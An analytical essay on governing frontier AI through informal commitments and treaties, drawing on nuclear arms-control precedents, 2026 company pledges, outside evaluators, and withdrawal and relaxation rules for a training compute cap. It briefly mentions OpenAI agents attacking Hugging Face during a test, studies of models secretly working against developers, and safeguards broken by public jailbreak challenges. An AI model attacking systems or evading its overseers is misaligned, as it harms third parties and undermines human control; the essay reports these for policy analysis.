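In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson argued that governments may choose informal agreements over treaties because they want to move quickly, keep a promise private, avoid ratification or stay free to change the terms. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a promise he could not have made by treaty in the days available. However, a government stakes less of its reputation on an informal promise than on a treaty, which makes the promise easier to abandon.

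Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated legal force as a matter of degree in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). An agreement is harder if its duties are binding and precise, and if it lets a third party interpret them. Hard law takes longer to negotiate and limits states' autonomy more, but it gives states more to lose by cheating. On their account, states should want hard law when a state could gain a lot by cheating and others would struggle to notice. Softer law is a better choice when states cannot yet tell how the rules will affect them.

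Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Nobody can reliably predict what the next models will do, but a secret training run could be valuable and hard to detect. One way to apply the theory would be to use non-binding commitments for testing methods, which are still changing, and binding ones for chip declarations and the training cap.

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), Kal Raustiala argued that an agreement is either binding or not, with no degrees in between. He treated how much states must change to comply and how closely they are monitored as separate features that vary independently. States that fear breaching a binding agreement often weaken its content. In 1987, by contrast, ministers from the North Sea countries made a non-binding declaration that they would cut some pollutants by about half by 1995, which went well beyond their treaties at the time. Many countries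 then met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen. Raustiala's argument suggests judging a promise on AI by its content and monitoring before its legal form.

### Nuclear limits without a binding treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never voted. Both countries kept to most of the limits anyway. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Each side retired old missiles as it deployed new ones, but the Soviet Union kept about 2,500 launchers and bombers and never made the cuts that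 entry into force would have required.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other's compliance with SALT II using satellites and by intercepting signals from missile tests. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of encrypting those signals and of developing a missile the treaty prohibited. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would stop following the limits, and it exceeded one that November by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. The restraint had lasted about seven years, until almost a year after the treaty would have expired.

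Moratoria on nuclear testing have lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped, while North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The test ban treaty's monitoring stations can detect all but very small explosions.

The moratoria on nuclear testing are weakest for very small explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the monitoring stations said it had detected nothing consistent with a test explosion at that time. Because the test-ban treaty was not in force, nobody could demand an on-site inspection to settle the matter. President Trump had already said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, though his energy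 secretary said no nuclear explosions were planned.

The 2013 interim deal with Iran had the closest monitoring. Iran and six other countries agreed on it in Geneva that November and began carrying it out on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and diluted or converted its roughly 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. In return it got sanctions relief that the White House valued at about $7 billion, much of it in instalments. International inspectors could visit the two enrichment plants daily and reported every month. The deal was for six months, but the parties extended it until the fuller agreement of 2015 replaced it in January 2016. Iran broadly kept its promises throughout.

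New START is a less encouraging example. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The US State Department later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 he said he wanted a new treaty instead of an extension. The following week, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side has had a right to inspect since the treaty expired, and satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines but not the warheads on a missile.

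Restraint held in these cases while each government could monitor the other's actions well enough and could respond by dropping its own restraint. Binding law also supported these voluntary commitments. Iran already had a legal duty to admit inspectors under its basic inspection agreement, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the superpowers from interfering with the satellites used to verify compliance with it.

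A non-binding commitment on AI would start with fewer advantages than the nuclear commitments had. Training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests, and the reward for cheating may be larger. When the United States exceeded a SALT II limit in 1986 by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles, the nuclear balance barely changed, and the Soviet Union had years to react. By the time a government discovered a prohibited AI model, its rival might already have used the model to build a better one.

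### What AI companies promised in 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

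The companies promised four layers of oversight. They would monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether a model hacks into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to building trust with "customers and the public". None of the four layers limits the size of the models a company may train.

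The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It would also be hard to tell whether a company had broken its promise, because the Accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The standards the companies have promised by 31 January might make their duties more precise.

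Two of the signatories had already promised something more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test, and he feared that a more capable version of that attack could do enormous damage.

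Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "employee-like access", that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the others need the cooperation of competitors or governments. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that the evaluators were a great idea and that "we will do the same". Both men were addressing the public, so no particular government or company was entitled to hold them to their promises.

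Companies may still be liable under existing law for breaking some voluntary commitments. If a company describes its safety practices falsely, consumer protection law could apply. So could securities law, which is relevant to Anthropic and OpenAI because both were preparing to sell shares to the public. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state can bring such a case whether or not the company has signed an accord, but the case provides no remedy to a foreign government that relied on the company's commitments.

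### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's evaluators began work about a month after the pledge. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

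The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed which conclusions rested on redacted material, so readers know where they have to trust its judgement.

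OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own task. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

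Several researchers said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

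OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought it might well satisfy the Accord, but not Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access". OpenAI's announcement did not mention that pledge. His view seems right, since the Accord asks only for an independent assessment of a company's controls, and few companies restrict ordinary employees to talking with approved colleagues. But no one had defined "employee-like access" when Altman accepted it, so OpenAI could largely decide what its promise meant after making it.

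### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic had already changed an older commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, the company described it as the first policy of its kind. The policy set out safety measures that had to be in place before models reached certain levels of capability, and it committed Anthropic to pausing training if the measures were not ready.

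Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now promises to publish safety goals and regular risk reports on its models. It would consider delaying development if it thought the danger was serious and it had a significant lead, but it no longer promises to stop if a competitor is close behind. The new text also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

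The company argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve some of the strictest security measures alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone.

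Critics replied that Anthropic had removed the promise just as it began to matter. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause has little value if it holds only when pausing is easy. Chris Painter of METR, which Anthropic later let in as an evaluator, worried that without fixed thresholds danger could build up gradually without triggering an alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

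Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is plausible and resembles Reagan's condition that the Soviet Union show equal restraint. But the United States could monitor Soviet missile sites, while AI companies know little about one another's unreleased models. If every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race. The pledge lasted 29 months and never caused a pause, so it was never really tested. Anthropic gives up some secrecy and staff time to the evaluators but does not have to fall behind, so that promise is easier to keep.

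Legislation can make a voluntary policy somewhat more binding. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can withdraw a commitment without penalty by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Preparation for a treaty, or a substitute

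The nuclear cases partly support both views. By the time formal talks on a test ban opened in January 1994, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had already stopped testing, which made a complete ban easier to imagine. But after the treaty was signed, the moratoria may have made ratification seem less urgent. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, testing did not resume, and senators faced few consequences for their vote. The interim deal with Iran led to a fuller agreement, but this was also a political commitment, and the United States left it in 2018.

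Self-regulation is already an argument against AI legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government that presents voluntary controls as sufficient has less reason to ask a legislature for binding ones, and still less to accept foreign inspectors. But the signatories have not ruled out binding rules, since the Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

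Some of the companies' own requests are for regulation. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants the law to require qualified outsiders to test models, and wants a government agency with the power to block dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A company that has already accepted a voluntary restriction has a commercial reason to want its competitors to face the same one, so voluntary commitments can lead companies to lobby for binding rules.

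However, that lobby may not want the kind of treaty MIRI proposes. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says the United States should keep its export controls on China while it seeks cooperation on safety. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also draws other companies into the race to build more powerful systems, and that the safety standards it encourages remain far too low.

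Evaluators build skills that a treaty would need. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or hard to understand. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem in many more data centres, so discovering it now is useful.

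But the evaluators have not tested whether rivals would trust the results. Anthropic chose METR, an American organisation, and still did not publish most of the key evidence because it might help other developers. Under the MIRI draft, some of the inspectors would be Chinese officials. They would need to confirm the size and type of a training run without learning how to reproduce it, which is a narrower task than judging a company's safety practices. Governments could practise this check before any treaty by letting a joint team verify the chip count and total FLOP of one declared run in each country.

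The interim deal with Iran is a good model for such a trial. It had specific duties, frequent inspections, benefits that arrived in stages and a six-month term that the parties had to renew. A similar AI commitment could expire after six months unless both governments renewed it and published what the joint team had been able to verify. Negotiators could then write procedures that had already been tested into a treaty, and a government that wanted to continue with promises alone would have to defend that choice at each renewal.

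## Changing, relaxing and leaving binding commitments

Governments can revise a political commitment as soon as they agree on new terms, and any of them can abandon it. A binding treaty is harder to abandon, so it needs procedures for changing its limits, loosening them once the danger has passed, and letting a state leave. A training cap would need such procedures sooner than most limits, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same cap.

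### Changing a number without new ratifications

Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Many governments would have to take each amendment through their legislatures, as they did the original treaty.

The Montreal Protocol avoids this for some changes. Its parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical that the Protocol already controls by adopting an "adjustment", which is how they brought forward the deadlines for CFCs. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries voting. Six months after the UN notifies the parties, the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

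The parties must amend the Montreal Protocol to control a new chemical, and each state decides whether to ratify the amendment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. It entered into force in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

National law also has to keep up with treaty adjustments. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its rules if the parties to the Montreal Protocol speed up a timetable. Without such a requirement, a change agreed abroad may have no effect on American companies. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a later decision by the parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not law that American courts could enforce. A US statute carrying out an AI treaty should therefore refer to the treaty's current training cap rather than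 a fixed number.

Even simple procedures for changing a treaty can be slow. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its lists of chemicals without ratification. In November 2019 they agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after attackers used one of these agents in Salisbury, England.

### How the MIRI draft changes its limits

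The MIRI draft allows rapid changes. Its technical body can revise definitions and procedures, although the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which states must declare a chip cluster, or the scope of banned research. These urgent changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them.

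If researchers discovered a training method that needed only a tenth of the usual compute, the director-general could lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day, and states would have to stop any training run above the new cap. If the United States or China refused to approve the change a month later, the old cap would return.

The draft leaves unclear whether either government could block the change before the thirty days were up. One provision gives each Council member a veto over all the technical body's decisions, but the provision on urgent changes mentions only a veto after the thirty days. An immediate veto would make the emergency power of little use, so negotiators should settle whether the draft allows one.

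Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But it also lets either country block a reduction in the cap. If algorithms keep improving, a deadlock has the same effect as loosening the cap, so it favours whichever government wants looser limits. The draft's research restrictions would reduce this problem only if they slowed that improvement.

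Amendments to the articles themselves take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. Other parties can recommend amendments, but they have no vote and do not ratify the result. For example, the United States and China could add a restriction on the Dutch chip-making industry after the Netherlands had ratified the treaty. The Netherlands could avoid the restriction only by withdrawing, which would mean giving up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Few parliaments would accept this. American senators would probably object too, since the president's representative would cast the US vote on amendments that the Senate had never seen.

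It would be better for the treaty to set a range for the cap, such as 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, which legislatures would approve when they ratified the treaty. The Council could then move the cap within that range, perhaps with the support of two-thirds of the other parties. A cap outside the range, or a new kind of restriction such as a limit on running existing models, would need ratification.

Under the MIRI draft, the other parties' main chance to influence the rules would be a review conference every three years. In that time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 500-fold if it kept doubling every four months. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

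More frequent conferences would not necessarily produce decisions. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026) reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over whether to mention Iran's nuclear programme. The treaty survived because nearly all governments still want to limit the number of nuclear powers. But a training cap, unlike the treaty's basic prohibition, cannot work for decades without revision.

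### Why states choose agreements that end

Fixed terms and exit clauses are normal in treaties. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement had a fixed duration and a withdrawal clause, but no escape clause (a provision that lets a state suspend a duty without leaving the treaty). More than 80 percent of the economic agreements had a fixed duration, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

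Koremenos attributes these choices to uncertainty. Later events can change who benefits from an agreement, and a government that fears getting stuck with a bad bargain may refuse to sign. A fixed term limits how long a bad bargain can bind the government, which can renegotiate or leave when the term ends.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she used this idea to predict that states would choose fixed terms more often when uncertainty is high and they are averse to risk, and less often when renegotiation is costly. Her data strongly supported these predictions.

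States raised the same concern when negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. The American and Soviet drafts set no end date for the treaty. West Germany worried that its industry would fall behind, and Switzerland thought nuclear technology was changing too unpredictably for a permanent commitment. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, Italy's representative compared such a commitment to an "iron corset" that might burst.

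Italy proposed a treaty that would renew itself periodically unless a state gave six months' notice to leave. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and the two superpowers settled on 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. The fixed term helped win over doubtful states. By 1995, the European allies no longer objected to a permanent treaty. The main resistance came from non-aligned states that wanted faster nuclear disarmament, but the parties extended the treaty indefinitely that year.

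A shorter commitment may also be quicker to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed or otherwise short term. The difference may partly reflect what the agreements covered, since governments may find it easier to settle a temporary arrangement on a minor issue.

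This evidence has limits for AI. Most agreements in a random sample are routine, and few require rivals to give up a technology they both consider decisive. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional environment also strongly influences how long states make their agreements last. The United States and China have no earlier AI treaty, so findings about countries with long treaty histories may not apply to them.

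A fixed term is also less useful if states cannot learn from the first period. Koremenos calls this problem "noise", meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Five years under a training cap without a catastrophe would not settle whether the cap had prevented one. Supporters would credit the cap, and opponents would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

### Seven conditions for loosening a cap

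A relaxation condition is one that must be met before a treaty's limits are loosened. Finke examined how such conditions might work for a cap on training compute, assuming that NATO's members and China had joined and that no state could remotely switch off another's chips. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed had a specific test for deciding that it had achieved its purpose.

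Finke assessed seven options against four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition captures whether the risks have fallen, even if companies try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps to change its mind. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. He suggests giving accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ratings are his own qualitative judgements.

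| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
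| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

If the treaty set no condition for relaxing the cap, the cap would last until all the parties agreed to end it. A time limit is simple, but the risks might be no lower when it expires. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects individual states, although other states may dispute whether the events justify leaving.

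An absence of AI-related incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because larger models could be dangerous even if those under the cap are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an incident. The high rating for verifiability therefore seems generous, especially as Finke acknowledges that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

A single global AI project would remove much of the commercial race, but governments might never agree to create one. If the cap could be lifted only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

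Progress in preparedness means better safety research and a society more able to cope with advanced AI. It is the only option Finke rates highly for accuracy. An expert council could judge this progress, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts and resent being bound by their judgment. Narrower tests could require a mathematical proof that a system is safe, a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, or a model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful content.

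The strength of a system's safeguards has already proved difficult to test. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When a public challenge opened the system to more people, several succeeded within five days. Parties that had relied on the first result to loosen a treaty's cap would have done so too early.

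Scher and colleagues suggest similar but more demanding conditions. These include years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious global project under international monitoring. The Executive Council would not have to follow these conditions, because they appear in the commentary and not in the draft articles.

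A relaxation condition is part of the treaty itself: all the parties negotiate it, and it takes effect later for all of them. Finke describes relaxation conditions as a kind of treaty reservation, which is a legal mistake. The Vienna Convention defines a reservation as a unilateral statement that a state makes when it signs or consents to a treaty, to exclude or modify some of the treaty's terms for that state.

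A treaty could prohibit reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its articles, and still contain relaxation conditions. Without such a prohibition, a state might try to ratify with a reservation under which its own duty to respect the cap would end in 2030. The other states would then have to decide whether to object, and whether they wanted a treaty with that state on those terms.

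### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends combining a fixed term with conditions that states specify later. The limits would apply from the start and end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

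A treaty could set binding limits first and leave the conditions for relaxing them to later negotiations. Nobody can yet specify an adequate level of safety, so trying to agree on the conditions first could stall negotiations while developers kept training larger models. The parties could also see how the limits affected safety research before deciding when to relax them. The 1985 ozone convention likewise left the details for later, but it imposed no binding cuts in the meantime.

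The weakness is that the extension needs the parties' agreement, so a government that wants the cap to end can refuse to extend it. It could also demand concessions for its consent, such as weaker chip export controls. Finke suggests letting a designated group of states decide, but that group would surely include the United States and China.

Reversing the default would give the bargaining power to the other side. If the cap continued until both countries agreed to lift it, a government that benefited from the restrictions could keep them in place long after the danger had passed. A government that expected this might not ratify at all. As a compromise, the cap could rise in steps if there were no agreement. If it rose tenfold every six months, for example, it would take eighteen months to go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors could test the models trained at each step before the next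 began.

New START shows how uncertain renewal can be. It had a ten-year term and allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed on that extension in early 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, and it ended in 2026. A five-year AI treaty would span at least one US presidential election, so the president who decided on renewal might not be the one who had signed it.

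Scher and colleagues chose an unlimited duration because they think making superintelligence safe could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but warn that it might not be enough. A government that shares their view of the danger would not want the cap to expire by default, but a less certain government may be willing to accept a cap of five years at most.

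### What different treaties require of a departing state

Even a treaty of unlimited duration usually lets a state leave. The MIRI draft copies a formula common in arms control, under which a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must explain its decision, but the formula does little to prevent withdrawal because the state itself judges whether the condition is met.

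Notice periods for leaving a treaty vary widely. A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention after 90 days, while the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice. Under the Paris Agreement, states could not give notice during the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice is given. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. President Biden rejoined within months, and Trump withdrew again after returning to office. The notice rules had delayed the first withdrawal but did not secure a lasting commitment.

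A state can use its notice period to prepare. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 after six months' notice and began building missile silos in Alaska two days later. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, also after six months' notice, and sixteen days later tested a type of missile that the treaty had banned. Japan gave two years' notice under the Washington Naval Treaty when its navy was already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as large as the treaty allowed.

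North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that it had already served the rest of its notice. Many governments never accepted this claim, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its withdrawal to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

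For an AI treaty, Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal. He wants the parties to be able to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to reach the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Four months is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*.

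The MIRI draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal and is meant to prevent it from building dangerous AI afterwards. During that year, the state must either remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory and place them under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in existing treaties.

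This rule would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. Every million H100s the United States surrendered would have cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price. As a Council member, the United States could also veto any plan for who would control the chips, leaving destruction as the only option. The earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website lets the inspection agency decide who controls them, so a departing state could not block the decision so directly. Under either version, a government determined to race would probably refuse to hand over the chips, and the other states would have to decide whether to use force.

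Scher and colleagues mention methods, left out of the draft, that would make the exit rule much easier to enforce. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. But each government would be giving a rival the means to shut down much of its computing capacity in a crisis, and hackers might find a way to do the same.

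### When a country outside the treaty begins to catch up

Suppose a country outside the treaty starts building a data centre for 100,000 H100s, and the parties discover this on the first day. Construction takes four months and training a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model takes another 58 days, so the country finishes the model about six months after it started building.

Under Finke's rule, a party that gave notice on the first day could start its own large run when the outsider's data centre opened. If it had more chips, it could finish first. But if it spent two months checking the intelligence and debating its response, it could not start until the outsider had nearly finished. Under the compute-cap draft, which requires six months' notice, even a party that decided immediately could not start until about then.

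Under the MIRI draft, withdrawing would not help the party, because it could not leave for a year and by then should have no large clusters. The parties would instead be expected to stop the outsider, starting with measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack the data centre.

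The treaty could not make such an attack lawful, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it and the UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft claims that self-defence may justify acting before superintelligence exists, but many international lawyers would reject this if no armed attack were imminent. Attacking a nuclear-armed country could also start a war as dangerous as the project the attack was meant to stop.

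Raising the cap would be a faster response than leaving. If the United States and China agreed that they had to keep ahead of the outsider, the director-general could use the emergency power to raise the cap immediately, since the draft does not limit that power to lowering it. The two countries could begin larger training runs that day while inspectors kept monitoring both. If one withdrew instead, the other would probably follow, and they would soon be racing each other as well as the outsider.

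Whether staying ahead would make anyone safer depends on the threat. If the main danger is that the outsider will use a powerful model against other countries, a better model could help those countries defend themselves, so Finke's short notice period makes more sense. If the danger is that nobody can control superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues believe, training another large model only adds to the danger, and the MIRI draft's barriers to exit make more sense.

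A four-month notice period would also be too long under a low cap. Finke based it on a limit roughly equal to what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could match the largest permitted run in twelve days with 1,000 H100s, which might fit in an existing building. No practical notice period would be short enough to deal with that, so the parties would need to track chips outside the treaty area.

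A party might instead claim that a non-party's progress released it from the treaty immediately. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke considers such progress a likely case. But the article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, which would be very hard to argue if the treaty already contained rules on countries outside it, as the MIRI draft does.

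### How hard leaving should be

An easy exit makes a treaty safer to join. A government that is unsure how fast AI will advance, or whether its rivals will comply, can ratify without risking a permanent disadvantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw, yet it has 191 parties and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. States stay mainly because they benefit from the treaty, and a longer notice period would give them little extra reason to stay.

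A right to leave a treaty can be useful even to a state that stays. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argues that Germany could lawfully leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in some circumstances, or give up that option in return for credible security guarantees. A country with an important role in making chips could bargain in the same way under an AI treaty. The United States and China would have much more leverage, because the treaty could not work without them.

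An easy exit also encourages states to prepare to race. If the United States could leave in four months, China would want to keep enough chips, electricity and trained staff to respond, and the United States would want the same. Each would see the other's preparations as evidence of a plan to leave. Under the MIRI draft, both countries would still have large clusters running existing models, so they could return to training quickly regardless of the notice period.

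Strict exit terms offer more reassurance if states believe the terms will work. But some governments would refuse to join, because ratifying the MIRI draft would mean accepting that they might one day have to surrender their chips to leave. Others might ratify and then cheat if they came to regret it, because they would lose less by training in secret than by withdrawing openly. Finke thinks violations become more likely if the treaty leaves states too little freedom, particularly when states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

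An easy exit doesn't reliably prevent violations. In 2023, Russia could have left New START with three months' notice. Instead, it suspended its participation, which no clause in the treaty allowed. This let it keep some of the treaty's benefits while refusing inspections.

The best compromise would be to let different duties end at different times. A departing state could stop applying the training cap after six months but would have to keep its chip register up to date and admit inspectors for another year. Other governments would then know what it was training and could respond to that rather than to what they feared. A similar provision in the Energy Charter Treaty lasts much longer, protecting existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left in January 2016, and an oil company began a case against it under the treaty the following year.

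A state that had decided to race might refuse to admit inspectors once the cap no longer applied to it. The refusal would breach its duty to accept inspections, which would still be in force, and the other parties would have earlier warning than if the state had started a secret project. The treaty could also require an emergency meeting within a week of any notice of withdrawal. If an outsider's progress had prompted the notice, the parties could agree to change the cap and keep the inspections going.

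### Predictable rules and the renewal date

Frontier developers would want to know the new limits well before they took effect. A company that buys chips expects to use them for about four years, so a five-year term covers little more than one generation of hardware. In the fourth year, the company would have to guess whether the cap would end before it could decide whether to order chips for larger training runs. If it wrongly guessed that the cap would continue, a competitor that had prepared for the end would have a large advantage.

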